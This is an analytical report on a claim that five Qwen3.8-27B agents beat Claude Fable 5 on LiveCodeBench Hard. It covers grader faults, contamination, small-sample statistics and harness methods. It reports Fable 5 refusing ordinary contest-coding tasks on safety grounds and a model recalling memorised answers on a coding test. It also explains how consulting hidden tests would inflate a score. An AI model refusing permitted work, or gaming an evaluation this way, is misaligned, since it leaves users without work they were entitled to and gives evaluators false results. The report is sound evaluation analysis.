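# Five Qwen3.8-27B agents against Claude Fable 5 on LiveCodeBench Hard

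## What was reported, and the systems involved

In early November 2026, no later than the 4th, the French site for software developers Developpez.com (2026) reported in *Une équipe de 5 modèles Qwen3.8-27B bat Fable 5 sur LiveCodeBench Hard* that a team of five AI agents had beaten Claude Fable 5 on LiveCodeBench Hard, a widely used coding test made up of difficult programming-contest problems. The team solved 9.6 problems out of ten, and Fable 5 solved 8.0. All five agents ran Qwen3.8-27B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Fable 5, which the American company Anthropic sells as an online service, was one of the strongest commercial language models of the year.

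Fable 5 got a single call, which is one request and one answer, with no retry, outside check or second opinion. A model can still reason at length within a call before answering. Qwen3.8-27B worked as a team of agents. An agent is a language model running in a loop in which it can use tools, such as reading files or running code, and act on the results. The software that runs this loop is called a harness. It prompts the model, gives it tools, runs checks and selects the answer to submit. A workflow is a harness whose sequence of steps, parallel tasks and checks is fixed in advance by its designer. According to Developpez.com, the result came from a workflow in Memdoor, a coding tool.

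### Two tests behind one headline

The claim that five agents "scored 9.6 in Memdoor" gives Memdoor a score that belongs to another group's harness. Developpez.com credits the 9.6 to "the authors' harness" (*le harnais des auteurs*). *¿5 modelos de IA chicos le ganan a uno gigante programando?* (Blanco, 2026), posted on 7 November on the blog of the hosting company Donweb, explains that Memdoor's developer was repeating an experiment this other group had published in August. The repeat covered ten problems, with five attempts at each. Memdoor's own workflow scored 9.8, the August group's harness scored 9.6, and a single call to Fable 5 scored 8.0.

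The August experiment was ten times larger. Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, took the 100 most recent problems in the hard part of LiveCodeBench and ran each system over all of them five times. Qwen3.8-27B solved 92.4 per cent inside their harness, and Fable 5 solved 90.4 per cent in single calls. They published their code on GitHub in the repository *GVS5H* by slee-persis, whose title includes the claim that five Qwen3.8-27B models "match" Fable 5, and a claim about price that needs separate treatment. The repository and the French article describe different runs, although both used the same model, team size, opponent and benchmark.

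| | August experiment | Memdoor rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Run by | Gao and colleagues | Memdoor's developer |
| Problems | 100 | the first 10 on the same list |
| Attempts at each problem | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B in the authors' harness | 92.4 out of 100 | 9.6 out of 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B in Memdoor's workflow | not part of the test | 9.8 out of 10 |
| Fable 5, single call | 90.4 out of 100 | 8.0 out of 10 |

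This also explains the different verbs. Over the full hundred problems the Qwen team led by 2.0 points. Gao and colleagues tested that lead for significance and got a p-value of 0.88, far above the conventional threshold of 0.05, so "match" is a fair word. On the ten problems the lead was 1.6 out of 10, proportionally eight times as large, and Developpez.com wrote *bat* ("beats"). But ten problems provide much weaker evidence than a hundred, and these ten were already part of the hundred. The rerun gives some evidence that another developer could get the method to work, but none about problems outside the first experiment.

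Blanco says the small models did win on the full benchmark, by 2.6 points. But that margin belongs to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a larger related model with 125 billion parameters, which scored 93.0 in the same harness.

It is unclear which scores came from new runs. Blanco reports that the Memdoor team rebuilt Gao and colleagues' harness with the exact original prompts, which suggests that the 9.6 did. Yet Blanco's count of 50 completed runs is only enough for one system, since ten problems attempted five times make 50. Gao and colleagues had already released the output of every attempt on every problem, so the team could have taken the 9.6, the 8.0 or both from those files without calling a model. If so, the only new measurement in the November story is Memdoor's 9.8. It is also unclear which version of the harness the 9.6 refers to. The paper describes two, and only the later one tests a candidate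 program on a problem's example cases before accepting it.

### Who ran the tests

Seven people wrote the August paper, and six of them list their affiliation as Persis Capital, which makes neither of the two models. The corresponding author is Simon (Sang Won) Lee, whose e-mail name, slee, also appears in the name of the GitHub account that holds the paper's code. Memdoor's code is under a different account, guregodevo, which suggests that none of the seven makes Memdoor. Blanco treats the rerun as an independent reproduction. That description needs a small qualification, because Memdoor's developer had no stake in the paper but did have an interest in promoting Memdoor, which the rerun ranked first.

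The paper has changed since it first came out. *Ledger-Based Self-Orchestration* (Vaughan, 2026), an early discussion for users of OpenAI's coding tool Codex, dates the preprint to 27 August and counts nine models. The version revised on 21 September has eleven. The two additions are probably Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, because the paper's reference list cites documentation for both that was accessed in mid-September. The abstract now leads with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's score of 93.0, while the repository's title still names the 27-billion-parameter model, so readers get a slightly different claim from each.

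Vaughan judged the gains real but conditional, and the paper describes them the same way. Some of the models tested did no better in the harness than alone, and some did worse.

### The authors' harness and Memdoor

GVS5H stands for "Gorilla vs. 5 Humans", where the gorilla is presumably the one big model. In the harness that Gao and colleagues describe, one model alternates between two main roles, manager and worker, so the "5" does not refer to a fixed group of five agents working side by side. Each call begins with an empty memory. Only a shared folder on disk carries over between calls, and it holds the problem, a plan, a page of notes and the current solution.

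The manager first writes a short strategy and a few starting tasks. A worker thinks about the difficulty and adds its ideas to the notes, without yet writing a program. The manager then picks one task, and a fresh worker carries it out and rewrites the solution. The harness runs the program on the problem's example cases where it can, and the manager either approves the solution or assigns another task, for at most ten rounds. Workers never communicate directly.

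If nothing goes wrong, those steps take five calls, one each for the plan, brainstorm, assignment, solution and sign-off. Many attempts took more. The 500 attempts with Qwen3.8-27B used 3,235 calls, or about six and a half per attempt, so "five agents" is best read as a label for the method.

The word "agent" is also a little loose here, since the workers have no tools beyond the shared folder. The harness runs the program and passes the verdict back to the manager. The method isn't quite a workflow in the strict sense either, because only the cycle of steps is fixed and the manager makes up the list of tasks as it goes. The paper stresses this and contrasts its design with earlier systems that put every problem through the same pipeline.

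Qwen3.8-27B solved 66.8 per cent of the 100 problems in single calls and 92.4 per cent of the same problems in the harness. Both figures are results for the same model, so a benchmark score means little unless the reader knows what software surrounded the model. Fable 5 was not tested in the harness because of the cost, so there is no harness score to compare with its 90.4 per cent.

Developpez.com describes Memdoor as a coding agent and a workflow runner. The coding agent handles tasks such as reading files, modifying code and running checks. For repetitive work, users can set up workflows that coordinate verification, parallel tasks and validation. The workflow that produced the 9.8 is called team-solve and is one of the examples included with Memdoor's code. It uses the method from the August paper, which anyone may copy under the permissive MIT licence.

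Gao and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B on their own server for the rerun, whereas Memdoor's developer, according to Blanco, used OpenRouter for the original, a gateway that passes each request to one of many hosting companies. Gao and colleagues had used OpenRouter for some of their other models and found that its routing was the main source of variation between runs, because different hosts may serve different builds of the same model or cut its answers short.

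### The two models

Qwen3.8-27B came out in August 2026. It is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and run it on their own hardware. It has 27 billion parameters and is dense, meaning it uses all of them to produce every token (a word or a piece of one). Many of its contemporaries use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, for instance, uses 6 billion of its 125 billion.

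Qwen3.8-27B is tiny by the standards of its own family. In July, Alibaba previewed a Qwen3.8 with 2.4 trillion parameters, about ninety times as many, and called it second only to Fable 5. Constantin (2026), in *Alibaba says Qwen3.8 is the world's No.2 AI model*, noted that the company had not yet released benchmark results or downloadable weights to support the claim.

The small version is appealing because it fits on modest equipment. Gao and colleagues stored it at eight bits per parameter, so the weights take up roughly 27 gigabytes and fit on a single large graphics card. Agent Community's *Local Agents Go Mainstream* (2026), a newsletter of 20 August, collected posts from enthusiasts who had run the model on hardware with less memory, including an RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card, and a Mac mini with 16 gigabytes. These posts are decent evidence that the model runs on such machines,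 but poor evidence of how well it works there. The newsletter's most striking claim, that versions compressed to four bits per parameter lost nothing on hard coding tasks, was posted by the account of the chatbot Grok.

Users can also adjust how much effort Qwen3.8-27B puts into reasoning before it answers. Gao and colleagues did not change that setting, so only the experiment's cap of 128,000 tokens per call limited the model's reasoning. Fable 5 had the same cap and ran at "high" effort, Anthropic's default.

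Fable 5 dates from June 2026. It is a closed model, so customers cannot download its parameters and instead send requests to Anthropic's servers or a reseller's. Anthropic has not disclosed the number of parameters, so headlines about small models beating a giant rely on a guess, though a safe one, that Fable 5 is much larger.

Anthropic has since replaced Fable 5 twice. Agent Community's *The Reliability Era Begins* (2026) mentions Fable 5.1 on 2 September, less than a week after the August preprint, so Fable 5 was still the newest model of the line when the preprint appeared, or had been until days before. Memdoor's developer kept Fable 5 as the opponent to repeat the experiment, but by November it was out of date. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, two days after Blanco's post. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as considerably cheaper and substantially faster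 than 5.1, and recommends it above all for long or difficult tasks.

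## What LiveCodeBench Hard tests, and what 9.6 against 8.0 can mean

Naman Jain and colleagues introduced LiveCodeBench in 2024. They took its problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, three websites that hold regular contests, and recorded the date each problem first appeared. They used the websites' own difficulty ratings to label every problem easy, medium or hard. "LiveCodeBench Hard" is an informal name for the problems labelled hard. The benchmark has since grown through numbered releases, and Gao and colleagues drew their 100 problems from version 6.

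The label "hard" is relative. Many of the problem codes that Gao and colleagues cite begin with "abc", for AtCoder Beginner Contest, a roughly weekly event whose problems run from A, the easiest, to G. The cited ones are D to G, so the hard split includes the later problems of a contest meant for beginners, along with problems from LeetCode and from AtCoder's tougher Regular Contest. Many working programmers would still struggle to solve them under time pressure, but they are far easier than the hardest problems in competitive programming.

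LiveCodeBench Pro, a separate benchmark, covers those harder problems. Its problems come from Codeforces, the ICPC (a contest for university teams) and the International Olympiad in Informatics, and it has its own easy, medium and hard levels. When it appeared in 2025, the best model solved 53 per cent of its medium problems at the first try and none of its hard ones. Models have improved greatly since, but a score on the hard split of LiveCodeBench still can't be treated as a score on LiveCodeBench Pro. None of the results discussed here come from LiveCodeBench Pro.

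### How a program gets its mark

Problem E of AtCoder Beginner Contest 396, one of the 100, is typical. The program must find a sequence of non-negative integers with the smallest possible sum that meets a list of conditions, each of which fixes the XOR of two of the numbers. XOR is an operation that compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ.

The problem statement includes a few example inputs with their correct outputs, called the public tests. The model reads the statement and returns a program. The grader runs the program on hidden tests and compares its output with the stored answers. A problem counts as solved only if the program passes every hidden test within the time limit, and there is no partial credit. Pass@1 is the share of problems solved when a model submits one answer to each. The August scores for Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-27B are pass@1 figures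 averaged over five runs through the problem list.

Hidden tests usually include very large inputs, which catch programs that are correct but slow. On a problem from contest 385, for example, the small model Qwen3.5-9B wrote a program that ran out of time because it checked its data one piece at a time, which can take about 40 billion steps on the largest inputs. The public tests tend to be tiny, so passing them proves much less than passing the hidden ones. The harness in the August experiment ran candidate programs only on the public tests, and only for 73 problems. It could not run the examples for the other 27, which come from LeetCode and use a different format.

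### Faults in the grader

The XOR problem also shows how a correct program can fail. Suppose there are just two numbers and their XOR must be 1. The rows "0 1" and "1 0" both satisfy the condition and have a sum of 1, so AtCoder would accept either. LiveCodeBench stores one answer and requires an exact match, so it rejects the other. Gao and colleagues found four such problems among their 100. For three, they wrote a checker that tests whether an answer meets the problem's conditions and reaches the best possible value. The fourth has a decimal answer, and they accepted small rounding differences, as the original contest did.

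The grader had another fault in the way it supplied input. Python programs can read input line by line in several ways, and for one of them the grader returned the first line every time, so even a correct program that used this method could fail. Of the 5,425 programs in the main part of the experiment, 371 used it, and the grader marked 86 per cent of those wrong, against 18 per cent of the rest. The Qwen team sometimes used this method, but Fable 5 never did.

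Gao and colleagues repaired both faults and graded the stored programs again without running any model a second time. The repairs changed the order of the two systems in the headline:

| System (100 problems, five passes) | Original grader | Input fault repaired | Answer keys repaired | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, single call | 87.4 | +0.0 | +3.0 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B in the harness | 84.4 | +5.4 | +2.6 | 92.4 |
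| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in the harness | 87.4 | +2.6 | +3.0 | 93.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in the harness | 87.6 | +1.4 | +3.0 | 92.0 |

Fable 5 led the Qwen3.8-27B team by 3.0 points under LiveCodeBench's original grader but trailed by 2.0 under the repaired one. The repairs look right on the merits, though readers may be suspicious because the method's inventors made them and their own method came out ahead. A contest judge would have accepted the programs in question, and Gao and colleagues applied the same rules to every system and published the original scores beside the new ones. They re-examined only programs that the old grader had failed and that had a known reason to be misjudged. As a check, they also re-ran every stored program (11,800 records) and found just 25 more that deserved to pass, which they left as failures.

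The repairs mean that this benchmark can't show which of two systems is better when they score a couple of points apart. A quirk in how a model reads its input changed one side's score by 5.4 points and didn't affect the other's. Someone who downloaded LiveCodeBench and repeated the August experiment without the repairs would probably find Fable 5 slightly ahead.

The same caution matters more for Memdoor's ten problems. If they included one of the four problems with several valid answers, and the rerun used the original grader, a system could have lost a full point out of ten on that problem alone.

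Some of Fable 5's failures also had nothing to do with programming skill. It refused to answer on safety grounds in six of its 500 attempts, which Gao and colleagues counted as failures, and returned no program for other reasons in three more. On the attempts where it returned a program, Fable 5 scored 92.1 per cent, against 92.4 for the Qwen team, which always returned one. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable, since a customer who gets a refusal has no program either, but it accounts for some of the Qwen team's small lead.

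### Old problems and contamination

The "live" in LiveCodeBench refers to a defence against contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in a model's training data. Contest problems leak into training data easily because organisers publish explanations after a contest and competitors post their programs, all of which stays on the web for anyone gathering training text. A model trained on this material may reproduce a solution almost word for word. Less obviously, it may reproduce only the trick that makes a problem tractable, though finding that trick is often most of the work of solving the problem.

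To address this, Jain and colleagues tested each model only on problems published after its training data ends. When they plotted scores against release dates, DeepSeek's models did markedly worse on LeetCode problems released after about September 2023 than on earlier ones, as you would expect if the models had seen the earlier ones in training.

That remedy no longer works for version 6 and the models of 2026. Nous Research's *NousCoder-14B*, about a small model trained for programming contests, reports a version 6 score on problems dated from August 2024 to May 2025. The AtCoder problems that Gao and colleagues cite by code come from contests held between late December 2024 and late March 2025. The problems had been public for over a year when Fable 5 and Qwen3.8-27B came out, and both companies very probably collected training data during that time.

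The set contains the 100 most recent hard problems in version 6 of LiveCodeBench, which ends in the spring of 2025. Blanco describes them as the most recent up to August 2026, which makes the set sound much newer than it was. Gao and colleagues write that choosing the latest problems limits contamination. It does, compared with choosing older ones, but it gives only weak protection for these two models.

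It is harder to say how much this inflates the scores. There is good evidence that Fable 5 can recall public solutions. In *Claude Fable 5 take two*, the software-security company Endor Labs reports running the model in the code editor Cursor on 200 tasks and scoring the code on whether it worked and whether it was secure. It confirmed cheating in 29 cases, and in 28 of them the model had recalled the answer from training. Endor Labs adjusted its scores for those 28 cases, which could otherwise have added up to 14 percentage points. Its tasks are quite different from contest problems, though, so we can't assume the same effect on LiveCodeBench.

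For Qwen3.8-27B the evidence is more circumstantial. Contest problems are standard training material because a computer can check the answers. Nous Research trained its 14-billion-parameter model, built on an older Qwen model, on 24,000 coding problems with checkable answers, and the model's score on LiveCodeBench version 6 rose from 60.79 to 67.87 per cent. Such training is legitimate if the benchmark's problems are kept out. But a score doesn't show whether a model learned to solve such problems in general or had already seen these particular ones.

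Contamination would probably raise both systems' scores in the headline comparison, though not necessarily by the same amount. Larger models tend to memorise more of their training data, which would favour Fable 5, but Alibaba may have trained its small model more heavily on contest problems, which would favour Qwen. The harness may also give Qwen more chances to reproduce a partly memorised solution, since several calls work on the same problem. Contamination can't easily explain the whole rise from 66.8 to 92.4, because the same model with the same training produced both scores.

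By November, Memdoor's developer could have run a cleaner test using ten or twenty AtCoder problems from September and October 2026. AtCoder publishes new problems most weeks, and these would have been newer than both models. The developer reused the old list to repeat the August experiment, which is a sensible aim for a replication, but any contamination in those problems also affected the rerun.

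### The two models' overall scores

On LiveCodeBench as a whole, Qwen3.8-27B looks about equal to Fable 5 even without a team or a harness. Qwen, the Alibaba group that builds the model, lists a score of 90.3 on version 6 in its model card, the page that accompanies the download. Vals AI, a company that tests commercial models, measured about 89.8 for Fable 5.

The results of the August experiment were very different. In single calls on the 100 hard problems, Fable 5 scored 90.4 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 66.8. The gap is smaller on the full benchmark partly because much of it consists of easy and medium problems, nearly all of which strong models solve. If a third of the problems were hard, a model that solved 66.8 per cent of those and all the others would score 88.9 overall.

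Even that generous assumption leaves Qwen3.8-27B slightly short of 90.3, so Alibaba's own test probably got more out of the model on hard problems than Gao and colleagues did. The settings are one possible reason. Qwen recommends a temperature of 1.0 for this model when it reasons before answering, but Gao and colleagues used 0.2 for single calls. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at a low value it picks the most likely token nearly every time. This can trap some models in repetitive loops, and several of the single calls ended in one. Qwen also recommends allowing up to 262,144 tokens of reasoning, about twice the experiment's cap. When Gao and colleagues raised the cap to 250,000 tokens, the score rose to 70.0, so the cap explains only a small part of the difference.

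The problems may also have differed. A score "on version 6" can cover the full collection or only a range of dates, as in Nous Research's test, and the newest hard problems may not be as difficult as the older ones. Qwen's model card gives detailed settings for several other benchmarks but none for LiveCodeBench. The two scores also came from different testers, and a grader may have had the faults described above. For these reasons, the half-point difference between 90.3 and 89.8 has no meaning.

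The model card's scores also suggest that the full benchmark is nearly saturated. Qwen3.7-Plus scores 89.6 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 scores 88.8, so four quite different models score within about two points of one another. The hard split separates models better, at least in single calls, which is a good reason for Gao and colleagues to have used it. Inside their harness, however, three of the five models they tested against Fable 5 scored between 92.0 and 93.0, so the hard split may be nearly saturated too.

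### What the scores count

The summary of *Une équipe de 5 modèles Qwen3.8-27B bat Fable 5 sur LiveCodeBench Hard* gives the 9.6 and 8.0 without a unit, but they are problems solved out of ten, not percentages. Fable 5 solved 90.4 per cent of the whole August set, and it could not have done so while solving only 8 per cent of the hard problems unless those were a small fraction of the set.

With five attempts at each of ten problems, a score of 9.6 means 48 successful attempts out of 50, and 8.0 means 40. Memdoor's own 9.8 means 49, so its workflow and the original harness differ by one successful attempt.

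The scores of 9.8 and 9.6 are too close to separate, which is why Blanco calls the rerun a technical tie. But both scores belong to Qwen3.8-27B, so their closeness is irrelevant to whether the small model beat Fable 5. Fable 5 scored 8.0, which is eight or nine attempts out of 50 behind, and whether that gap is convincing depends on what one counts.

### Why ten problems are so few

Two invented results show how much the number of problems matters. In the first, one system solves all 10 problems and another solves 8. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two small sets of successes and failures, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.47, meaning that two equally good systems would show a gap at least this large nearly half the time. In the second, one system solves 96 of 100 problems and the other solves 80. The gap is slightly smaller, at 16 percentage points instead of 20,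 but it is about 3.6 standard errors wide (a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation), and chance alone would almost never produce it.

Each system made 50 attempts in the rerun, five at each problem, and attempts at the same problem are not independent. If a problem depends on a trick that a model doesn't know, the model will probably fail all five times, and the last four failures add little evidence to the first. Fisher's test on 48 of 50 against 40 of 50 gives a p-value of about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the test assumes that all the attempts are independent.

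Statisticians have a simple formula for this. With ten problems and five attempts at each, the number of independent observations that the data are worth is roughly

50 / (1 + 4ρ)

where ρ (rho) measures how alike the attempts at one problem are. If they are no more alike than attempts at different problems, ρ is 0 and the data are worth the full 50. If every problem is either always solved or always failed, ρ is 1 and they are worth 10.

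The August results allow a rough estimate of ρ for Fable 5. If the model had the same 90.4 per cent chance on every problem, its score would typically vary by about 2.9 points between passes over the 100 problems. The interval that Gao and colleagues report implies only about 1.1 points. So Fable 5 seems to fail mostly the same problems each time, which puts ρ at around 0.85. Five passes are too few to estimate ρ precisely, but at that value the 50 attempts on ten problems give about as much information as 11 independent attempts.

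The strength of the evidence depends on how the failures in the rerun were spread across problems. Suppose Fable 5 failed two problems in all five attempts and solved the other eight every time, while the Qwen team failed one other problem twice. The permutation test from the August paper, which compares the systems problem by problem, would then give a p-value of 0.5. If instead Fable 5 failed each of the ten problems once, and the Qwen team failed two of them once, the scores would still be 8.0 and 9.6, but the p-value would be about 0.008, because the team would have done better on eight problems and worse on none. Fable 5's steadiness in August makes the first case much more plausible than the second.

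A low score on ten problems is also not unusual for a model as good as Fable 5. If it always failed the same 10 of the 100 problems and always solved the other 90, its average would be close to its August average. It would then score 8.0 or lower on about 26 per cent of random ten-problem samples, because those samples would include at least two of the problems it fails.

If Memdoor's developer took the 9.6 and the 8.0 from the files that Gao and colleagues had released, the ten problems are part of the August experiment, and we can calculate the results on the other 90. The Qwen team succeeded in 462 of its 500 attempts and Fable 5 in 452 of its 500. On the first ten problems the counts would be 48 and 40, which leaves 414 and 412 successes in the 450 attempts on the other 90, or 92.0 per cent against 91.6. Eight of the ten attempts by which the team led would therefore have come from the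 ten problems behind the November headline. New runs would change these counts somewhat, but the August averages show that the first ten problems can't be typical of the hundred.

### What the hundred problems can establish

The August experiment supports a claim of rough equality. From the differences on individual problems, Gao and colleagues calculated with 95 per cent confidence that the Qwen team was at most 0.8 points behind Fable 5. By the same calculation, it might be almost 5 points ahead.

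Their p-value of 0.88 makes the two systems look more alike than the data do. They compared five models with Fable 5, and more comparisons mean more chances of a fluke, so they used a standard adjustment (Holm's) that raises the p-values to compensate. Without it, the p-value for Qwen3.8-27B would be around 0.25 or 0.3, which is still no evidence of a real lead. But a high p-value is not evidence of equality either, and the lower bound of 0.8 points is a better argument for the word "match".

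These calculations account only for chance in which problems were selected and how each attempt went. They assume that the repaired grader is correct and that the systems were fixed in advance. The second assumption is doubtful, because Gao and colleagues had already run the original version of their harness on these same 100 problems, with other models. The later version, which produced the 92.4, allows up to ten rounds of work instead of four. It also adds the check against public tests, a step that recovers ideas from calls that run out of tokens, and limits on the length of the notes. Any lessons they drew from running the original version therefore came from the same problems they used to evaluate the later one.

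Improving software by looking at where it fails is legitimate, but a system tuned on a set of problems will usually do somewhat better on that set than on new problems of the same kind, because some of the changes fix peculiarities of the set. Developers usually guard against this by keeping some problems aside and using them once, at the end. The size of the effect here is unknown. It could easily account for a lead of 2.0 points, but it is very unlikely to account for a gain of 25.6, especially as the additions are general ones that would help on most contest problems.

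Memdoor's workflow raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Its developer scored it on ten problems whose results were already public. If the developer also tried several versions and reported the best, the 9.8 would be too high, because with only ten problems a couple of lucky attempts would be enough to put one version on top. Nothing in the public accounts indicates that this happened. The developer took the first ten problems on the list rather than picking ten for their results. If the list is in date order, those ten would still be a poor sample, since neighbouring problems often come from the same few contests.

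More attempts at the same ten problems would measure each system's success on them more precisely, but would add little information about how it does on other problems. At the estimated ρ of 0.85, a hundred attempts at each of ten problems would be worth fewer than 12 independent observations. One attempt at each of a hundred problems would be worth 100, with a tenth as many attempts.

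## How five runs of one model can solve more problems than one

A language model chooses each token partly at random, so it can fail a problem once and solve it on the next try. A harness can use this by collecting several attempts and choosing among them. It can also return a failed program to the model for repair, or split the work into roles such as planner and coder. Designers often combine these methods, and readers can't tell from the phrase "five agents" which methods produced a score. The agents may have worked on the problem separately or as specialists passing one draft around.

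### Independent attempts

Suppose a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, and no attempt affects another. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.6 and five attempts, this comes to 1 − 0.4^5, or 99 per cent.

Researchers call the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct pass@k. To measure it they usually generate a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and work out how often a random draw of k attempts would include a correct one:

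1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that solves a problem in three of ten attempts has a pass@1 of 30 per cent and a pass@5 of about 92 per cent on that problem.

The formula with p assumes that failures are independent, which they rarely are. Take a model that can never solve 15 per cent of the problems and solves each of the others 70.6 per cent of the time. Its average success rate is still 0.6, but five attempts solve only about 85 per cent of the problems, and even a thousand attempts would not solve the rest.

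A leaderboard published on 2 September by Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular framework for building websites, gives a small real example of failures concentrated on one task. Fable 5.1 attempted 21 programming tasks three times each. It succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs, a pass@1 of 92 per cent, and solved 20 of the tasks at least once, a pass@3 of 95 per cent. If failures were independent, a task would fail three times in a row only about once in 2,000, and the model would almost certainly have solved all 21. Instead, three of the five failures were on the same task.

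The best-known study of repeated attempts is *Large Language Monkeys*, which Bradley Brown and colleagues published in 2024. They tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. The model fixed 15.9 per cent of the bugs with one attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each, it produced at least one working fix for 56 per cent of them. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43 per cent.

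But the 56 is a pass@250 figure, and the benchmark's own tests identified the working fixes. Brown and colleagues also tried mathematics problems, where they had no such tests. After 10,000 attempts, a small Llama model had produced the right answer at least once for more than 95 per cent of the problems. Choosing an answer by voting, or by scoring the answers with another model, gave the right one for only about 40 per cent.

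### Voting

Voting is the simplest way to choose among several answers, because it doesn't require knowing which one is right. In the example with p = 0.6 and five independent attempts, at least three are correct 68 per cent of the time, which is much closer to the 60 per cent of a single attempt than to the 99 per cent that perfect selection would give.

Voting lowers accuracy on problems that the model usually gets wrong. If each run has a 40 per cent chance of being right, a majority of five is right only 32 per cent of the time. The model that can never solve 15 per cent of the problems scores 72 per cent under voting, slightly better than the model with the same chance on every problem, because its successes are concentrated on problems it usually gets right.

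Voting on programs is harder than voting on numbers because two correct programs seldom have the same text. The harness has to run all the candidates on the same inputs and group those that give the same outputs. Grouping can help because wrong programs often fail in different ways. If no two wrong programs agreed, two correct ones would be enough to form the largest group, and the 68 per cent would rise to 91. In practice, models tend to repeat their mistakes, especially when the problem statement is easy to misread. Grouping also works poorly on problems with several valid answers, such as the XOR problem from AtCoder contest 396, because two correct programs can give different outputs and split the vote.

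DeepMind's AlphaCode, from 2022, was an early large-scale system of this kind. It wrote up to a million programs for each contest problem and threw out the more than 99 per cent that failed the example tests, which could still leave thousands. A separate model then wrote new inputs, and AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on them, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, and submitted one from each of the ten largest groups. It solved 34.2 per cent of the problems its developers had held back for evaluation. AlphaCode therefore voted only among programs that had passed some tests, and because it could make ten submissions per problem, it could solve a problem even if the largest group was wrong.

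### Choosing by running tests

Programs are easier to check than most of what language models write, because a computer can run them. Running the public tests first eliminates programs that crash, misread the input or solve a different problem. Many of a model's random failures are of these kinds, but a program can pass the public tests and still be wrong.

A simple task might ask a program to find the largest sum of any unbroken stretch of one or more numbers in a list of whole numbers. The public tests might be the list 2, −1, 3, with the answer 4, and the list 1, 2, with the answer 3. A common faulty program sets its best sum to zero at the start and replaces it whenever it finds a larger one. It passes both tests, but on the list −5, −2 it returns 0 instead of −2.

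AlphaCode's developers checked by hand how often weak tests let wrong programs pass. In samples from two older benchmarks, 30 and 60 per cent of the solutions that passed every test were wrong. Those tests decided the final score, and contest problems usually come with only two or three public examples.

A model can also write its own tests. In *CodeT* (2022), Bei Chen and colleagues at Microsoft had a model write both programs and tests, then favoured programs that passed many of the tests and agreed with many other programs. This raised the pass@1 of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, from 47.0 to 65.8 per cent.

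With this approach, one misunderstanding can affect both the program and the test. A model that overlooks the rule about containing at least one number will write the faulty program, and may also write a test that expects 0 for the list −5, −2. The faulty program would pass that test, and a correct one would fail it. As a partial remedy, contest programmers write a second program that is slow but obviously correct, and compare the two programs' outputs on many small random inputs. This catches errors in a clever algorithm, but not a misreading of the task that both programs share.

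Comparing candidate programs on new inputs can expose bugs without anyone knowing the right output in advance. If one program returns 0 for the list −5, −2 and another returns −2, at least one of them has a bug. Someone still has to decide which, but that is easier than judging two whole programs. Here, a quick look shows that no stretch of the list adds up to 0, so the first program is wrong.

Dacheng Li, Shiyi Cao and colleagues used this idea in *S\** (2025), a method they tested on LiveCodeBench with twelve models of different sizes. It generates several programs in parallel and repairs each one using the results of the public tests. It then compares the surviving programs in pairs. For each pair, a model writes inputs on which the two programs should differ, and chooses the better program after both have been run on them. With this method, a 3-billion-parameter model outscored GPT-4o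 mini. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had retrained for reasoning scored 85.7 per cent, close to the 88.5 per cent of OpenAI's o1 at high effort.

Newer systems decide where to direct their attempts as they work, instead of generating a fixed batch and selecting from it afterwards. Gao and colleagues cite ARIADNE (2026), which keeps a shared record of the work and runs a tree search over possible programs. This kind of search puts more effort into branches that have scored well so far. It depends on accurate checks even more than selection at the end does, because a misleading early score can send later attempts in the wrong direction.

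### Keeping the hidden tests out of the choice

All of these methods would invalidate a benchmark score if they used the hidden tests. A harness that made five attempts and submitted whichever passed the hidden tests would report pass@5 as if it were pass@1. The model with p = 0.6 would score 99 per cent, but the harness could not repeat that on a new problem, where there are no hidden tests to consult. Using hidden tests would also compromise repair, because a failing test reveals an input that the program handles wrongly and usually the correct output.

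Gao and colleagues rule this out by designing their harness never to run a program on the hidden tests, which are used to grade the final program after the work is over. On the 27 LeetCode problems the harness has no test results, so the manager has to judge the programs by reading them.

A side effect of the input fault in LiveCodeBench's grader supports this account. The harness ran candidates as ordinary programs, where every way of reading input works, so it sometimes reported to the manager that a program had passed its examples when the grader later marked that program wrong. A harness that used the grader's verdict to choose programs would have avoided these. The published code also lets others check what information reached the model.

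The evidence against a leak of hidden tests is less direct for the November rerun. Blanco reports that Memdoor's developer rebuilt the August harness with the original prompts, which makes a leak into the 9.6 unlikely. That does little to rule out a leak into the 9.8, which came from Memdoor's own workflow. Nothing suggests that the workflow used hidden tests, but reading its code, which is also public, would settle the question.

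### Repair after a failed test

Repair uses a failed attempt to guide the next one. When a program fails a public test in the August harness, the manager receives the first failing case and must assign either a fix or a change of approach. The test result overrides the manager's assessment, so the manager can't declare the problem finished while the program is still failing. An independent attempt would start from nothing, discarding a program that may have been nearly right.

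The method works best on small mistakes, such as a wrong boundary or a forgotten special case. It does much less for a program built on the wrong idea, because the model tends to patch the existing program. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their design, where every worker inherits the notes and the current program, so a poor early decision influences all the later ones. A worker can also replace a correct program with a wrong one if the public tests don't reveal the difference.

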